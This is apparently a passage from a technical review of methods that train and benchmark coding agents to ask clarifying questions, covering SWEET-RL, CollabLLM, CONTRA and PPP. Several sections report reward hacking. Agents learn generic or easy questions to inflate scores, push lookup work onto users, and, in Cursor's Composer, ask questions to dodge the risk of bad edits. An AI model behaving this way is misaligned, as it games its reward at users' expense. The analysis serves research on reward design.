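*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a system in which one agent looks for missing information and asks for it while another writes the code. In results from March 2026 on vague versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues, this system solved 69.40% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.20% for a standard single agent. It also asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Dividing the work this way improved the same model's results, so some of the failure to ask probably comes from the setup around a model and could be fixed without training.

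*CONTRA*, from October 2026, filters questions by checking whether the answers would change the program. For each possible question, a model writes two plausible answers, such as "duplicates share an email" and "duplicates match in every field". It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs for one answer agree on an output and most programs for the other agree on a different output. A bug in a single program is therefore less likely to trigger a question than in ClarifyGPT. CONTRA also drops questions that the request or the user's replies have already settled.

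The researchers compared it with the earlier methods on *ClarifyCodeBench*, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and allowing up to five questions per task. In the table, precision is the share of a method's questions that matched a new annotated question, and recall is the share of annotated questions that the method asked. Both are averages over the four models. In direct prompting, the model simply chooses between asking a question and writing code.

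| Method | Precision | Recall | Pass rate, GPT-5.5 | Pass rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% | 56.1% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 63.7% | 55.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 64.0% | 53.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 64.6% | 57.3% |

CONTRA asks much better questions than the others by this measure, but the code hardly improves. With GPT-5.5 alone, recall rose from 15% under direct prompting to 37%, yet the pass rate went up by only about two percentage points. Its lead over the best earlier method was 0.6 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.2 with Gemini, which could easily be chance. (The benchmark and the method also share several authors, so an independent test would be welcome.)

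One likely reason is that strong models guess many of the missing details correctly. Fang and colleagues warn that models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make guessing easier. CONTRA also does not account for how likely each answer is, so a question can pass the filter even if the agent is almost certain of the answer.

### Why the results may not carry over to training

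In all these tests, the agent's habits are fixed before it interacts with the simulated user, so flaws in the user are fairly harmless. If an overly helpful user reveals too much in reply to "Any other details?", an untrained agent that occasionally asks this will score a little higher than it should. An agent in training would talk to the same user thousands of times and might learn to open every conversation with that question. It would then have an excellent pass rate on the benchmark without having learned anything about which details matter. Testing more untrained agents wouldn't show whether this happens.

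These experiments give some idea of how strongly a reward based on tests would encourage asking questions. On *Ambig-SWE*, answers raise the pass rate considerably, so attempts with useful questions should often receive more reward than attempts without them. On *ClarifyCodeBench* with GPT-5.5, doubling the share of annotated questions the model asks raises expected reward by about 0.02 under all-or-nothing scoring. A penalty of 0.1 per question would cancel that gain.

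## Training on the finished code: SWEET-RL and CollabLLM

SWEET-RL and CollabLLM, both published in 2025, train small language models to talk to a simulated user before they finish a piece of code. Both reward code that works at the end of the conversation, and neither applies a fixed penalty per question. They differ mainly in how they decide which of the model's messages deserve credit for the result.

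### ColBench

Zhou and colleagues developed SWEET-RL on their own benchmark, ColBench, which covers programming and web design. In a programming task, the agent gets a short description of a Python function, along with the function's name and inputs. The function can be up to 50 lines long, and the description leaves out many of its conditions and edge cases. The simulated user sees the reference code and may explain it briefly in reply to questions, but may not write code. The conversation lasts at most ten rounds. The agent then gets a reward of 1 if its function passes all ten hidden tests, and 0 otherwise.

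Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the functions, descriptions and tests, using passages of web text as inspiration. Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if the function passed its own tests, which left 10,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for evaluation. This filter shows that the reference code and the tests agree, but not that an agent can learn everything it needs to pass the tests by asking the user. For training, they also recorded 15,000 conversations in which Llama 3.1 70B played the user and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the agent.

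One evaluation task is to write a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. In the reference code, the answer is yes if the tribe already has recognition, or if some record shows an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and three documents. Zhou and colleagues print three conversations about this task. The simulated user told GPT-4o and the untrained Llama 3.1 8B that the ratio was 25%. It told the trained Llama 3.1 8B four times that it wasn't sure of the ratio, although the simulated user could see the number in the reference code.

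None of the three agents submitted a function that works. The trained agent's version looks for the wrong field names, so it returns "no" for every input in the format the reference code expects. The agent is partly at fault because it never asked for the field names, but better questions wouldn't have helped it get the ratio from a user that kept saying it didn't know.

### Crediting a single question

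Suppose an agent asks three questions about "remove duplicate records", writes the function and passes. The reward of 1 arrives after four messages and says nothing about which of them helped. Ideally, each message would get credit for how much it changed the agent's chance of success. With invented numbers, that could look like this:

| The agent's message | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit |
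|---|---|---|---|
| When do two records count as duplicates? | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Should the function remove the duplicates or only flag them? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Which record should it keep? | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| The finished function | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

The basic form of group-relative training gives all four messages the same credit, including the redundant second question. If the agent asks the right questions but then makes a mistake in the code, the reward is 0, and training makes the good questions less likely along with the bad code. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such attempts "honorable failures". These errors in credit can average out over enough attempts, but longer conversations require more attempts.

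Nobody knows the true chances in the table, so SWEET-RL trains a second model to estimate the credits, and CollabLLM estimates them by simulating how the conversation would continue.

### A critic that sees the reference code

SWEET-RL uses a critic, a model that scores an agent's actions during training. It gives the critic the reference code, which the agent never sees. If that code converts emails to lower case before comparing them, for example, the critic can more easily judge a question about capital letters. The agent works without the critic after training, so real users don't need to supply reference code.

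The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which earned a higher reward. Write $A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c)$ for the critic's score of the agent's message $a_t$, given the conversation so far $o_t$ and the reference code $c$. With a plus sign for the better conversation and a minus sign for the worse one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

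where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the total score of the better conversation rises above that of the worse one.

It may seem odd to compare totals when the aim is to score single messages. The table shows why this can work. Let $V_t$ be the agent's chance of success before message $t$, and let $R$ be the final reward. If the conversation so far fully determines the user's reply, the credit for each message is $V_{t+1} - V_t$, with $R$ taking the place of $V_{t+1}$ for the last message. The credits then add up to

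$$\sum_t A_t = R - V_1$$

which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the example. Two conversations about the same task start with the same $V_1$, so the difference between their total credits equals the difference between their rewards.

The tribe example shows that the condition about the user's reply doesn't hold in practice. When the user withholds a number it usually gives, the agent's chance of success drops through bad luck, and a good question ends up in the losing conversation. The loss also depends only on totals, so a critic could fit any one pair by giving all the credit to the last message. It has to learn how to divide the credit sensibly from patterns that recur over thousands of pairs.

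Zhou and colleagues tested indirectly whether it does. They had an untrained agent write several candidates for each message and let the critic pick one. This raised the success rate more than using a critic that couldn't see the reference code, or using an ordinary language model as the judge, which tended to favor messages for their length and formatting. A model trained in the more usual way, to predict the chance of success as a number, also did worse. In one conversation, it predicted a 97% chance that a confusingly worded message in the second of ten rounds would lead to success.

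The critic in SWEET-RL is a language model too, and its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the $L$ tokens (words or parts of words) in the agent's message:

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. A message scores well if the trained critic assigns it a higher probability than the frozen copy does. Dividing by $L$ keeps long messages from getting larger positive or negative scores merely because they contain more tokens.

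### Training the agent on the critic's scores

Once the critic is ready, training the agent requires no further conversations. The method takes a recorded conversation up to some turn and has the agent write 16 candidates for the next message. The critic ranks them. The method picks one at random from the top half, $a^+$, and one from the bottom half, $a^-$, and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a language model on such pairs:

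$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^+ \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid o_t)} - \beta' \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a^- \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid o_t)}\right)$$

The agent $\pi_\phi$ becomes more likely to write the first message and less likely to write the second than it was at the start of training. The reference code $c$ doesn't appear in this formula because the agent has to choose its message from the conversation alone.

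Because the critic sees the reference code, it may favor a lucky guess over a clarifying question. Suppose one candidate asks which record to keep and another assumes the newest. If the reference code keeps the newest, the critic may prefer the guess, even though the agent had no way of knowing it was right. On other tasks with the same opening, the reference code keeps the oldest record, and the same guess scores badly. Zhou and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average, so exact credits that take account of the reference code lead to the same expected update as exact credits that don't. Their proof covers ordinary policy-gradient training on fresh conversations. SWEET-RL uses a learned critic, old conversations and DPO, so the proof makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

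### Results on ColBench

All the figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the programming tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no questions | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Untrained, with questions | 22.4% | 34.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 40.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 56.8% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% | 44.0% |
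| SWEET-RL, no division by message length | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Rejection fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate the recorded conversations that succeeded. According to Zhou and colleagues, the agent often memorized the solutions to the training tasks. Multi-turn DPO compares whole conversations, so it favors every message in the better one. SWEET-RL solved 6 percentage points more tasks than multi-turn DPO. With 1,000 evaluation tasks, a gap this large is unlikely to be sampling error.

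Most of the benefit seems to depend on the reference code. Without it, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, which uses no critic. The critic also needs plenty of data. With only 3,000 recorded conversations, SWEET-RL again did worse than multi-turn DPO. The division by $L$ was essential, because agents trained without it wrote shorter and shorter messages until they solved almost nothing.

The methods ranked in the same order when the agent was Llama 3.1 70B, trained on conversations recorded with the 8B model. It solved 35.0% of tasks before this training, 41.8% after multi-turn DPO and 45.6% after SWEET-RL. Rejection fine-tuning reduced its success to 31.9%, probably because the model was imitating a weaker agent.

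It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better questions. The last message in a conversation is the code, and a critic given the reference code should be good at telling correct code from incorrect code. An agent trained on its scores could improve by asking better questions, by writing better functions, or both. It would help to test the trained agent with no questions allowed, or with every missing detail supplied in advance. The published comparison includes neither test for trained agents.

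### No live user and no price

SWEET-RL trains offline, so the agent never talks to the simulated user during training. The 16 candidate questions at each turn get no replies, so the agent can't find out by trial and error that some phrase makes the simulated user recite the whole function. It could still pick up such a habit indirectly. If recorded conversations that contain "Any other details?" succeed more often, the critic may learn to score that question highly, which would train the agent to ask it.

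Offline training also has a drawback. As the agent improves, its questions start to differ from the recorded ones, and the recordings don't show how the conversation would continue after the new questions. Zhou and colleagues chose offline training to avoid the expense of live conversations with people, but the simulated user in their recordings could have answered live.

The reward does not penalize questions, so an agent that succeeds after nine rounds earns as much as one that succeeds after a single round. The agent's prompt includes an instruction, in capital letters, to try to ask clarifying questions. Every task leaves something out, so the agent gets no practice with requests that are already clear. In the tribe example, the trained agent put several questions into most of its messages, and it went back to the ancestry ratio after the user had already said it wasn't sure. Zhou and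 colleagues present this conversation as an example of learned information-seeking, which it is, but a busy user might have found it tiresome.

### CollabLLM's reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a message by simulating what happens after it. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, and the agent continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times from the same point, and the average score of the resulting conversations is the reward for the message. If $m_j$ is the agent's message at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ the conversation up to and including it, $t^f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, this "multiturn-aware reward" is

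$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(t^f \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right]$$

The score of a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) = S(t, g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + J(t)$$

For code, $S$ measures how well the last solution in the conversation does on the tests. The middle term is a penalty for the number of tokens the user has to read and write. $J$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges how engaging and interactive the agent is. On the coding tasks $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a 100-token question with a 20-token answer adds 0.06 to the penalty. The penalty is capped at 1, so tokens after the first 2,000 don't increase it.

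An agent told to "remove duplicate records" could write the function straight away or ask what counts as a duplicate. The numbers are again invented.

| | Writes the function | Asks what counts as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations with passing code | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| $S$, on average | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Token penalty | 0.50 (1,000 tokens) | 0.35 (700 tokens) |
| $J$, on average | 0.30 | 0.60 |
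| Reward | 0.13 | 0.92 |

A reward for the immediate reply alone would give the question $S = 0$, because a question contains no code. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a function that splits a text file into tokens. The untrained model converted the text to lower case and removed common words without asking. The simulated user later corrected the model, but the final function was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and its final code passed every test. A judge of helpfulness rated the untrained model's opening reply above CollabLLM's questions, and the test score was zero for both. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the questions, especially when it covered the next two or three turns.

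In a separate comparison on document writing, training with simulated continuations worked better than training on immediate rewards, and a two-turn window balanced results and compute use well. But a short window misses some value. If the agent needs four answers before it can write working code, its first question may receive no reward from the tests within two turns.

CollabLLM lets the agent show the user some code, hear what is wrong with it and try again, which ColBench's programming tasks don't allow. A question then has to be more useful than a guess followed by a correction to be worth asking, as it would with a real user.

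### BigCodeBench-Chat

For the coding experiments, Wu and colleagues took 600 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that involve calling many different library functions. The simulated user sees the full problem, with no details removed, and makes the request in its own words. Wu and colleagues print the simulated user's instructions for the document task, which are to start with vague demands, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes.

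This is closer to how people behave than a prompt with two sentences cut out. However, the missing details differ between conversations and are not listed, so the benchmark can measure whether the final code works, but not whether the agent asked about the right details.

The agent was again Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues first had GPT-4o play the agent in conversations about 500 problems, and used the multiturn-aware reward to rank its candidate replies at each of 2,627 turns. They trained one version of Llama to imitate the best replies and another with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies. They then trained both versions further in live simulations, the first with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and the second with more DPO.

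| Agent | Pass rate | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (judge's score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.3% | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 11.0% | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Imitation | 11.7% | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 14.0% | 1,350 | 40.7 |
| Offline DPO | 12.3% | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 13.0% | 1,310 | 52.0 |

The coding gains are small. The best version's pass rate was 3 percentage points higher than that of the same model instructed to ask questions, and with 600 problems that difference could be chance. Its 4.7-point lead over the plain untrained model is more convincing. Live training helped in both cases, by 2.3 and 0.7 points. The paper's headline 18.5% average improvement across its three tasks is relative, so on code it amounts to going from 11.0% to 13.0%.

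Interactivity improved far more, but the training reward included a judge's score for interactivity, so this mainly shows that the agent learned what the reward asked for. The drop in tokens is better news, because an agent that asks more questions might easily have produced longer conversations. (The study that Wu and colleagues ran with 201 people was about writing documents, not code.)

They also tested whether the coding agent had learned when to ask, using a set of clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. The agent asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. It answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90% before training. Training had made it more likely to ask in general, but only partly better at telling when a question was needed. This is to be expected from a reward that subtracts only a few hundredths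 of a point for an unnecessary question.

### What the two rewards leave unpunished

| | SWEET-RL | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a conversation | 1 if all the tests pass, otherwise 0 | Test score plus a judge's score, minus a penalty for length |
| Credit for one message | Score from a critic that sees the reference code | Average reward over simulated continuations |
| Simulated user in training | Only in recordings | Live, for continuations and online training |
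| Cost of a question | None, up to ten rounds | About 0.0005 per token, capped at 1 |

ColBench's reward doesn't penalize a redundant question unless the agent runs out of rounds. The critic might learn to score such questions lower, but only if they turn up more often in losing conversations. CollabLLM applies a small penalty for the question's tokens, but asking it may still raise the total reward. The judge's printed instructions use three levels of interactivity, and the highest requires the agent to ask all the relevant questions. If the levels map evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, moving up one level adds 0.5, which equals the penalty for 1,000 tokens. If the judge mistook a redundant question for a relevant one and moved the agent up a level, the gain would far exceed the question's token penalty.

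CollabLLM's penalty covers reading and typing, but not the time a user spends looking up an answer. The word budget of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also leaves out that time.

Neither reward distinguishes code that passes because the agent asked good questions from code that passes because the simulated user revealed too much. CollabLLM's length penalty even favors the second case if the user reveals everything in one short reply.

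Wu and colleagues argue that simulating how a conversation continues after a message is a better basis for assigning credit than learning from finished conversations. Simulation shows what the message leads to, whereas messages that occur in successful conversations may only be correlated with success. SWEET-RL is open to this objection, although it rules out differences in task difficulty by comparing conversations about the same task. The objection is weaker for CollabLLM only to the extent that its simulated user behaves like a real one, because its three short continuations show how GPT-4o-mini would respond to the message.

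### What later work has built on them

The success rates of both methods are now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and GPT-4o was the strongest comparison model on ColBench. Researchers still use ColBench and the ideas behind both methods.

*Le Critique* (August 2026) also trains language models with a critic that is given information hidden from the agent, and it names SWEET-RL as the most closely related work. The critic in *Le Critique* predicts the expected reward at every token instead of scoring whole messages, and the agent learns from these predictions by policy gradient instead of DPO. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that giving this kind of critic the reference answer to mathematics problems made the training reward rise faster, but performance on a separate test peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting to a small training set. SWEET-RL's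 10,000 tasks may have protected it from this overfitting.

Instructions like CollabLLM's have become a common way to create simulated users. But in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that the gains from training with such a simulated user didn't carry over to people.

ColBench has stayed in use longest, and newer methods use it with a live simulated user. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini answering its questions. The untrained model solved 14.0% of tasks. Training with three existing reinforcement learning methods raised this to between 32.7% and 35.2%, and their own method, which also rewards an agent for obtaining replies that change its next step, raised it to 42.6%. Early in training, every attempt received the same final reward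 in 31% of the groups of attempts, so a method that used only that reward would have learned nothing from those groups. *EAU* (2026), from October, trains on ColBench with a live simulated user that the system can replace partway through if it finds a reason to in the training logs.

Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 40.3% of the ColBench tasks without further training, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash solved 38.2%. These rates are not strictly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' because the simulated user was different. Such models should not find it hard to write functions of at most 50 lines, so much of the remaining difficulty probably lies in getting the missing details from the simulated user. Some tasks may be impossible to solve because the simulated user never gives those details.

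## Training with a price on each question: PPP

SWEET-RL and CollabLLM give an agent little or no penalty for asking a question. In November 2025, Sun and colleagues published a training method that penalizes questions more when they make more work for the user. They call it PPP, short for "productive, proactive and personalized". The agent should complete the task, ask useful questions, and ask them the way each user prefers. Training takes place in UserVille, their environment that turns existing benchmarks into vague requests and provides a simulated user the agent can question.

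### A task in UserVille

For software tasks, UserVille takes reports of problems in real projects and makes them vague, which cuts the SWE-bench reports from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent has tools for reading the project's code and an `ask_user` tool for asking the simulated user questions. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, plays the user live during training and answers from the precise report.

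The agent is Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance. It trains for 200 steps, with eight attempts at each task. Fixing the bugs and running the projects' tests would take too much computing power, so the agent only has to name the functions that need editing. The task score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the functions needing edits that it named). If the developers changed two functions and the agent names those two and one other, it scores 0.8.

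Each task appears 13 times in the training data, once with the precise prompt and 12 times with a vague one. The 12 vague copies differ in what the user prefers. One user wants very short questions, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants no questions at all. For evaluation, Sun and colleagues add eight preferences that the agent didn't see in training, such as a preference for questions in Italian or for questions that include a joke.

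### Low, medium and high effort

The simulated user's effort ratings fall into three classes:

- **Low effort:** the answer is in the precise prompt.
- **Medium effort:** the user can't or won't answer, for example because it doesn't know.
- **High effort:** the user answers with information from beyond the precise prompt, as a person might after reading documentation or searching the code.

The earlier questions about "remove duplicate records" illustrate these classes. The table classifies them by the definitions as written, which GPT-5-Nano might not always follow.

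| The agent's question | Effort | Price |
|---|---|---|
| When do two records count as duplicates? | Low | 0 |
| Any other details? | Low | 0 |
| Should the function remove the duplicates or only flag them? | Low | 0 |
| Which index does the database keep on the email column? (The user says it doesn't know.) | Medium | 0.1 |
| The same question (The user finds out and answers.) | High | 0.5 |

PPP therefore penalizes only questions that go beyond the precise prompt. The generic question and the redundant one incur no penalty, because that prompt answers both. The size of the penalty depends partly on how the user responds. For the database question, it is five times as large if the user answers as it is if the user gives up.

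It isn't clear where the simulated user would get information that isn't in the precise report. Unless the setup gives it more material, GPT-5-Nano has to rely on what it learned about the project in training or make something up. If it makes something up, the agent loses 0.5 reward for a false answer. A person who searched the code for half an hour would at least find something true.

### The reward

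The reward for an attempt is the sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{pref}}$$

The effort term adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions were low-effort. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference term adds another 0.05 if the agent followed all the user's preferences, and otherwise subtracts a penalty for each violation.

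Some violations lower the reward far more than any effort penalty does. If the user wants no questions, asking even one subtracts 1, as much as a perfect task score adds. If the user wants at least three questions, the agent loses 1 for each question short of three, so an agent that asks none ends up with a negative total even if it names exactly the right functions. For these two users, whether the agent should ask depends on the user's preference and hardly at all on how useful the answer would be.

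In preliminary experiments, agents trained with neither the effort penalties nor the bonus asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 51% were good. Agents trained with only the penalties asked 0.81 questions per task, of which 90% were good, and agents trained with both asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. The penalties accounted for most of the change, and the bonus seems to have kept them from suppressing useful questions. Sun and colleagues chose the sizes of the penalties and the bonus because they produced sensible behavior in training, and did not derive them from the time people spend answering.

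### What clipping does to the price

PPP limits each reward to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing the attempts at a task. A failed attempt has a task score of 0, so any penalty would take its reward below 0, and the limit raises it back to 0. As a result, penalties for questions lower the agent's reward only when it succeeds.

This example uses the agent from the theory section, which passes 40% of the time when it guesses and 80% of the time when it has the user's answer. It assumes that the user always answers, that the reward for the code is 1 or 0, and that there is no preference term.

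| | If the code passes | If the code fails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| High-effort question, without clipping | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| High-effort question, with clipping | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Without clipping, the agent should guess. With clipping, the question is worth exactly as much as guessing.

More generally, let $p_0$ be the chance of success without the answer, $p_1$ the chance with it, and $c$ the price. Without clipping, the question is worth asking if $c < p_1 - p_0$. With clipping, the condition becomes $p_1(1 - c) > p_0$, or

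$$c < \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Clipping raises the break-even price in the example from 0.4 to 0.5, and the increase is much larger on hard tasks. If an answer raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the break-even price is 0.05 without clipping and 0.5 with it. With clipping, the agent therefore increases its expected reward by asking at any price below 0.5, even if the user has to search the code for an answer that probably won't save the task. If each search took half an hour, a hundred such tasks would take 50 hours of the user's time and yield five extra successes.

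Clipping also helps on impossible tasks, where penalties would otherwise teach the agent not to ask questions. With clipping, every failed attempt scores 0 whether or not the agent asked, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

The 0.05 bonus raises the reward only for failed attempts, because a passing attempt already has the maximum reward of 1. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and four of them asked one low-effort question each. If silent attempts don't get the bonus (the definition leaves this open), the rewards are 0.05 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. Training then strongly pushes the agent to ask low-effort questions on tasks that it always fails. This could help an agent that rarely asks, but the agent gets the bonus whether or not the answers are useful.

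These examples assume a reward of 1 or 0 for the code. Function localization allows partial scores, which the bonus can raise and the penalties can lower. An attempt with an F1 of 0.8 and one high-effort question gets a reward of 0.3. With an F1 of 0.4, the reward is 0, and further high-effort questions don't reduce it.

There is also some doubt about the formula itself. As Sun and colleagues print it, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

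$$A_i = \frac{\text{clip}(R_i, 0, 1) - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

which clips the attempt's own reward but not the rewards in the mean. If all eight attempts fail and half of them asked a medium-effort question, the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, so every attempt gets an advantage of +1 for failing. More likely, the training program clips all the rewards first, as the examples above assume, and the printed formula is careless. Sun, Zhou and colleagues, in *PPP-Agent*, have released the training script, and anyone who wants to reuse these prices should check the clipping there first.

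### Results on finding the right functions

Sun and colleagues tested the agents on 488 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with vague prompts and all 20 preferences. They also trained versions of the agent with parts of the reward removed. In the table, the effort score is the percentage of attempts that they classify as low-effort for the user. The preference score is the percentage in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only attempts with at least one question.

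| Agent | Task score (F1) | Effort score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| PPP | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| PPP without the effort term | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| PPP without the preference term | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task score only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| GPT-5, no further training | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 |

Training raised the task score by almost 18 points, but the effort and preference terms contributed little to the gain. An agent trained on the task score alone reached 56.77, slightly better than PPP. Sun and colleagues argue that penalizing effort also improves task performance, because an agent without the penalty asks hard questions instead of useful ones. The drop to 53.35 without the effort term fits this argument, but the result from training on the task score alone doesn't. Differences of three points or less between single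 training runs could easily be due to chance.

The clearest result is that two agents can be equally good at the task but very different to work with. The agent trained with PPP had the same task score as an agent rewarded only for the task, but its effort score was 33 points higher.

However, an agent could get an effort score of 100 by opening every conversation with "Any other details?" and then giving wrong answers. An attempt counts as high-effort if the prompt is vague and the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything. This is reasonable, since the user then has to find and correct the mistake. But if the agent asks one easy question before giving the same wrong answer, the attempt counts as low-effort, even though the user has the same mistake to correct and has also answered a question.

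PPP's agent doesn't write nonsense, but some of its improvement may come from this rule. On vague prompts, the share of tasks in which it asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100% during training. With precise prompts it seldom asked, so it had learned to tell the two kinds apart. (Telling an 11-word prompt from a 194-word one is not very difficult, and a request with one missing detail would be a better test.)

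### Without a price, agents push work onto the user

Sun and colleagues also found that the average number of questions per task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 during training with PPP. Most of the increase came from low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer, perhaps because the agent first learned to ask and then learned what this user could answer. High-effort questions stayed rare.

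Without the effort term, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing. Sun and colleagues describe this agent as "lazy" because it asked the user for information instead of looking for it. The reward encourages this because reading through a project takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, whereas a question takes one step and the task score doesn't count the user's time. In the duplicate-records example, such an agent might ask which fields can differ between two records for the same customer, when it could query the database itself.

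The agent asked more questions, but its task score was no better than PPP's. The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-5-Nano both answers the questions and rates the effort of answering them. Its ratings depend on whether the answer is in the precise prompt, so they don't measure how long a person would need to answer.

Training with real users doesn't remove the problem. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

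Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. The model then does better by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the answer is useless. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous prompts, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking and write the code. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. They don't say what the change was. In UserVille, an agent asks questions to gain information, and answering takes the user effort. Composer had learned to use questions to avoid the risk of a bad edit, which works even if it gains no information.

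### From finding functions to fixing bugs

Naming the right functions is only part of fixing a bug, so Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent on complete bug fixes, using the first 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent had to edit the code, and they used the projects' own tests to judge whether it had succeeded.

| Prompt | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
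| Vague | 0.29 | about 0.36 |
| Precise | 0.558 | about 0.530 |

After training, the agent asked 1.8 questions per task on vague prompts, up from 0.1 and more than it asked when it only had to find functions. It had therefore learned to ask questions even on a task it hadn't trained on. These questions probably account for most of its improvement on vague prompts, because it did slightly worse on precise ones, according to a footnote. If the improvement had come mainly from getting better at finding its way around a project, the agent should have improved on precise prompts too.

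With only 100 tasks, either change could be due to chance. If both are real, training recovered about a quarter of the performance the untrained agent lost to vague prompts, but slightly reduced performance on precise ones. The trained agent asked almost two questions per task, yet still scored 17 points lower with vague prompts than with precise ones. Some of this gap may come from details it never asked about, and some from difficulty using the answers.

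### Checking the headline claims

In the paper's results section, 44.11 is the F1 score with vague prompts and 64.50 the score with precise prompts, and the agent couldn't ask questions in either case. The introduction presents the same increase as evidence that interaction "dramatically improves task success". The 20-point difference is how much vague prompts lower the score. It indicates how much asking questions could help, but doesn't measure any improvement from asking. When the untrained model could ask questions, its score didn't improve at all.

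PPP's score of 56.26 lies between the two, which suggests that asking questions recovered a good part of the loss. The comparison is rough because PPP's score is averaged over 20 kinds of user, including one who wants no questions.

The paper also reports that PPP leads GPT-5 by an average of 21.6 points. This average covers the task, effort and preference scores on two benchmarks: function localization and a web research task for which Sun and colleagues trained the agent separately. Nearly all of the lead comes from the effort and preference scores, which closely follow the rewards that PPP trained on. The task scores contribute less than 4% of it, and on function localization they are nearly equal, at 56.26 for PPP and 55.83 for GPT-5.

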